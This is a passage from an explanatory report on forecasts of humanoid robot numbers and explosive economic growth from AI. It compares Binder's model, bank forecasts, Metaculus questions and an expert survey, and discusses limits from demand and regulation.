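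Robots could help sooner by working on construction sites day and night, because shorter construction delays also shorten the doubling time. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past, partly by managing construction better. One of his readers guessed that production could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of such AI. No data supports either guess, and both depend on AI far more capable than a useful factory robot needs.

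Binder's transition model does include robot labour, and its total number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Denain and Rivière instead estimate yearly production. If production rose steadily from 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million over three years, companies would build about 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids in that time. If production doubled again in the fourth year, the four-year total would reach 12 to 22 million. Binder's figure is near the top of this range.

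Binder checks his model against the Epoch range, which is useful because his industry tables don't show individual parts such as reducers. But his four years begin when machines can do every job and a planner directs investment perfectly, while Denain and Rivière's begin when demand for humanoids takes off and people still run the factories. The check also covers only the early years. For robots to reach the hundreds of millions in Binder's eighth year, they would have to help expand the gear works, magnet plants and chip factories as well as the assembly lines.

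## Forecasts of robot numbers and growth, and what they assume about demand and regulation

Binder's model reaches hundreds of millions of robots within eight years because it starts with full automation and assumes perfect planning. Investment banks try to forecast what will happen, including how many robots people will buy. Their forecasts go as high as 3 billion humanoids, but over decades, and the growth they predict doesn't depend on robots building robots.

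### Bank forecasts as doubling times

Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts that annual humanoid robot shipments will rise from 20,000 in 2025 to 90,000 in 2026, 1.2 million in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. The number in use would reach 300 million by 2040 and 3 billion by 2060. An earlier version of the forecast, described in The Star's *Three billion humanoid robots in service worldwide by 2060?* (2025), put sales at 1 million in 2030 and the number in use at the same 3 billion in 2060.

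Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts just over a billion humanoid robots in use by 2050. The bank expects 13 million by 2035, according to the website OODA Loop. Its earlier forecast for the United States, based on a study of 831 types of job, was 63 million humanoids by 2050, which the bank has since raised to 78 million. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) gives the bank's latest figures for Chinese shipments. J.P. Morgan forecasts that American production will reach 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, according to *JP Morgan*, a Greek news report by Dnews.

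| Forecaster | What it counts | Forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America Institute | World shipments a year | 20,000 in 2025 to 1.2 million in 2030 | 10 months |
| Bank of America Institute | World shipments a year | 1.2 million in 2030 to 10 million in 2035 | 20 months |
| Bank of America Institute | World stock | 300 million in 2040 to 3 billion in 2060 | 6 years |
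| Morgan Stanley | Chinese shipments a year | 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030 | 15 months |
| Morgan Stanley | World stock | 13 million in 2035 to 1 billion in 2050 | 2.4 years |
| Morgan Stanley | American stock | 40,000 in 2030 to 8 million in 2040 | 16 months |
| Morgan Stanley | American stock | 8 million in 2040 to 63 million in 2050 | 3.4 years |
| J.P. Morgan | American production a year | 300,000–400,000 in 2030 to 1.5 million in 2035 | 2.2–2.6 years |

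In forecasts that cover several periods, the growth rate falls as the number of robots rises. If robots were building robots, the rate would at least stay constant. If the number doubled every year, the 300 million humanoids forecast for 2040 would become 3 billion in 2043 rather than 2060.

The short doubling times before 2030 don't require a feedback loop either, because people can expand a small industry quickly. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers' present plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, which is more than the 1.2 million Bank of America forecasts for 2030. They also calculate that if production kept doubling at its recent pace, it would reach about 75 million humanoids in 2031, roughly 40 times the bank's figure for that year, but they consider this extrapolation very speculative.

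The banks' methods help explain why growth slows in their forecasts. Morgan Stanley's 63 million American humanoids would do work worth about $3 trillion in wages, or $48,000 per robot, roughly one worker's pay. A forecast that counts the existing jobs robots could take can't go far beyond the number of workers, so it can't predict an industrial explosion, in which most robots would do work that doesn't exist yet.

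Most of the gap between the forecasts of 1 billion and 3 billion humanoids comes from household robots. Bank of America expects 62% of its robots, or nearly 1.9 billion, to be in homes by 2060, while Morgan Stanley expects only 80 million household robots by 2050. Outside homes the two forecasts are close, at about 1.1 billion for Bank of America and 930 million for Morgan Stanley. A robot that does the laundry adds little to the industry that makes robots, so the larger forecast isn't much closer to explosive growth.

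Morgan Stanley's price forecasts already look too high. It expects a humanoid in a rich country to cost $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050, but AgiBot's revenue in early 2026 was about $31,000 per robot. Going from the 3,000 humanoids shipped in 2024 to a billion takes about 18 doublings. A price fall from $200,000 to $50,000 over that range works out to about 7% per doubling, the slowest rate in Davidson and Hadshar's table of other industries. If prices fall faster, robots could spread faster.

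Banks also have an interest in these markets because they earn money when clients trade shares and when companies go public. Along with its higher forecast for China, Morgan Stanley raised its price target for Leaderdrive, a maker of precision robot parts, by 72%. At the start of 2026, the bank expected 14,000 Chinese shipments that year, but it raised this to 28,000 and later to 50,000. The Next Web warns that a forecast that rises so quickly can fall just as fast. J.P. Morgan's forecast depends heavily on Tesla, because most other American makers aim for only 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year, and the four others that the bank highlights would make at most 120,000 between them.

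### Musk and the forecasting websites

Elon Musk predicted at Davos that robots would outnumber people within the next few decades, according to Exame's *Robôs podem substituir milhões de humanos até 2050*. If he meant by 2050, the number of industrial robots, 5 million in 2025, would have to double about every 2.4 years to match today's population. Morgan Stanley's world forecast has the same pace, so even Musk's prediction doesn't require an industrial explosion. His target for Tesla is much more extreme. It could mean doubling production every eight weeks until the end of 2027, and Tesla has missed such targets before.

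Forecasters on the website Metaculus have no robots or shares to sell, but some questions there attract few forecasts. Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions on the site with their report. For another Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, the middle estimate from 19 forecasters was August 2030. Building a computer from finished parts is a useful test of dexterity, but it would be little evidence that robots could make the parts.

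The 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.5 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. Bank of America's yearly figures add up to only 2.9 million humanoids of every kind by then, and the bank expects industry to buy them first. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about whether a robot that learns new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000. Forecasters raised the probability from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026.

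### What economists and AI experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked more directly about growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030, then forecast American economic growth both overall and under the fastest level of progress.

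The Forecasting Research Institute led a survey that included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as people are now. The institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. Economists gave this scenario, which is close to full automation, a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

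| Group | Expected growth, 2045–49 | Growth in the rapid scenario | 80% range in the rapid scenario | Doubling time in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 20 years |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 16 years |

These answers are far below Binder's one-year doubling. The economists here accepted something close to full automation and still expected 3.5% growth, although Binder argues that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly denying full automation. Karger and colleagues find that people disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will advance.

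Even so, the survey tests Binder's claim only indirectly. In its scenario, machines can do "most tasks", but the remaining tasks could still limit growth, and the scenario doesn't specify how widely firms use the machines. The survey also measures GDP, which can rise much more slowly than physical output.

The economists expected modest growth because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and robot factories take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an explosion by only a few years, because AI workers would join firms much as skilled employees do. He adds that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. This is good evidence about how fast software spreads, but weaker evidence about machines, because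 someone has to build and install them.

The survey's dates partly support Binder's view. Its rapid scenario describes 2030 and its long-run growth question covers 2045 to 2049, so even a ten-year delay would leave time for a few doublings before then. Slow adoption alone can't easily explain growth of 3.5%. The economists must therefore also expect lasting limits, such as remaining human tasks or weak demand.

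The survey is least informative about extreme growth because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year when they combined individual forecasts into one distribution. They did this so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the measure of disagreement. The top tenth of the AI experts' distribution reaches that cap, and some experts forecast much higher growth. In the combined figures, 11% growth therefore looks the same as the 26% a year that Cotton-Barratt suggested as a threshold. The researchers also kept answers from only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted. The economists among the 121 were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

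Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave much higher odds in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Karger and colleagues summarise their view as roughly a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. The review was last revised in July 2024, according to the reference list of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so it came before most of the growth in humanoid production and before Binder's calculations. The estimate is a judgement the two researchers made after weighing the arguments, including possible limits from regulation, physical resources and the difficulty of controlling AI. It covers a much longer period than the survey, which could explain part of the difference between them.

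### Would anyone buy so much?

Sceptics object that output can't keep doubling because people don't want a new car every other day. Car production would have to double 14 times from today's level to give 8 billion people a car that often, and land and waste heat would stop growth first, after six to eight doublings. But people could have enough cars much sooner. If everyone in the world owned one and replaced it every ten years, factories would need to make 800 million a year, about three doublings above today's level.

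Binder first replies that most people are far from having enough. He estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or 3.3 doublings. Cheap production would also create new wants, such as custom-built houses and round-the-clock personal care.

This is a good answer for the first few doublings, provided people can pay. If robots replace workers, many people could lose their wages just as goods become plentiful, and the robots' owners don't need ten times as many houses. Falling prices would help people who still have an income, since the same money buys ten times as much when goods cost a tenth as much, but they wouldn't help people with no income. Demand would then depend on who owns the robots and how much governments redistribute.

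Consumer demand can limit growth even if consumers don't buy most of the output. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, factories mainly make machinery, materials and more factories for one another, but investors normally build factories because they expect someone to buy the final product. Suppose half of output goes to consumers and half to new factories, and consumers stop wanting more once they have ten times as much as today. The firms that serve them no longer need to expand, so machine makers lose most orders other than replacements. Investment can help the economy reach the point where people have enough sooner, but it doesn't by itself change how much they want.

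Military rivalry could keep demand growing beyond it. No fixed number of weapons is enough for a government that wants to be stronger than its rival. Binder points out that with annual doubling, a two-year lead means four times the production. In their Forethought conversation, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage. This is the best of the three replies for later doublings, because the buyers are governments, which don't need to find customers. But it assumes an arms race, which governments could agree to limit.

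A listener to that conversation objected that an AI system might work out how much wood and labour a chair needs, but would find it harder to learn how much a particular person wants the chair. Prices now convey much of that information. If a factory system doubled every year, there would be little time to find out that it had built the wrong things.

The Next Web reports that more than 150 Chinese companies are competing in a home market of only about 14,000 humanoids in 2025, and that only a minority of buyers are satisfied. Demand is weak because the robots can't yet do enough, not because people already have all the labour they want, so the present market doesn't settle any of these questions.

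### Could regulation stop it?

Robots can't multiply quickly unless governments let companies build factories and use the machines. Bank of America lists safety certification among the main obstacles and says that standards for robots working beside people are still developing, which slows approval for industrial use. Companies may also hesitate if they don't know who will pay when a robot injures someone. Residents can oppose a new mine, power line or factory, and a single refusal can delay everything that depends on it. Fortune (2026) writes that Bank of America's path to 3 billion robots involves hurdles "no forecast can fully model". Morgan Stanley expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s and thinks household robots in particular will need public and regulatory acceptance.

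Slow permitting makes construction take longer, which slows growth without stopping it. A rule that requires a person to do some task can cap growth, because that task then limits total output.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could prevent explosive growth everywhere. If one American state banned robot factories, companies could build them in the next. If the United States refused to build them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

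The arithmetic supports him if the permissive country can grow that fast. A country with 1% of world output that doubled every year would match the rest of the world in about seven years, if the others grew by 3%. But a country that small can't make all its own chips, magnets and precision parts. It would depend on suppliers in the countries that restrict robots, and those suppliers could refuse to sell. China would be much harder to stop, because it already makes most of the world's humanoids and controls much of the supply chain.

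Recent events give each side some evidence. China has made robots a national priority, and the central government has told local authorities to offer cheap land and encouraged banks to lend on easy terms. Investors have followed, and China received about 46% of the venture capital that went into humanoids in early 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). This fits Binder's view that supportive places gain an advantage, but China also had cheaper suppliers and faster construction, so policy isn't the only reason for its progress.

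Governments can act quickly when they see a danger. According to Binder, the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. It has also banned imports of Chinese humanoids, and J.P. Morgan expects that US security concerns could lead to tariffs or other measures on foreign robots and industrial equipment. These measures don't limit how many robots an American company may build. Rivalry between countries seems to be producing trade barriers and support for domestic producers, which could make robots more expensive at first but give each side a reason to build more of them.

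Morgan Stanley forecasts 302 million humanoids in China and 78 million in the United States by 2050, about one for every four or five people now living in each country. This forecast doesn't include the kind of race that Binder describes. If one country let its robots double every year while the other held back, the gap between them would be far larger. Davidson and MacAskill consider the possibility that an authoritarian state loses the race to develop AI but still achieves industrial dominance, though none of the forecasts here includes a probability for that outcome.

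### Which forecasts give a probability

The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder pointed out that showing an explosion is possible does little to establish how probable it is. The estimates of growth after full automation and Denain and Rivière's estimates of production after a surge in demand don't include the probability that those conditions will arise. The banks do predict what will happen, but they give single numbers without saying how likely those are to be wrong.

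The survey by Karger and colleagues and the review by Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to giving a probability of explosive growth. The surveyed economists give a 14% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and the review gives a 50% chance of explosive growth once AI can replace labour. Multiplying the two gives a 7% chance of explosive growth by 2100, and including the chance that AI reaches that level after 2030 would raise the figure. The economists would put it much lower, because even in the rapid scenario their typical forecast gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7% a year in the late 2040s. The main disagreement is therefore about whether capable machines would lead to fast growth, which a higher probability of capable AI would not resolve.
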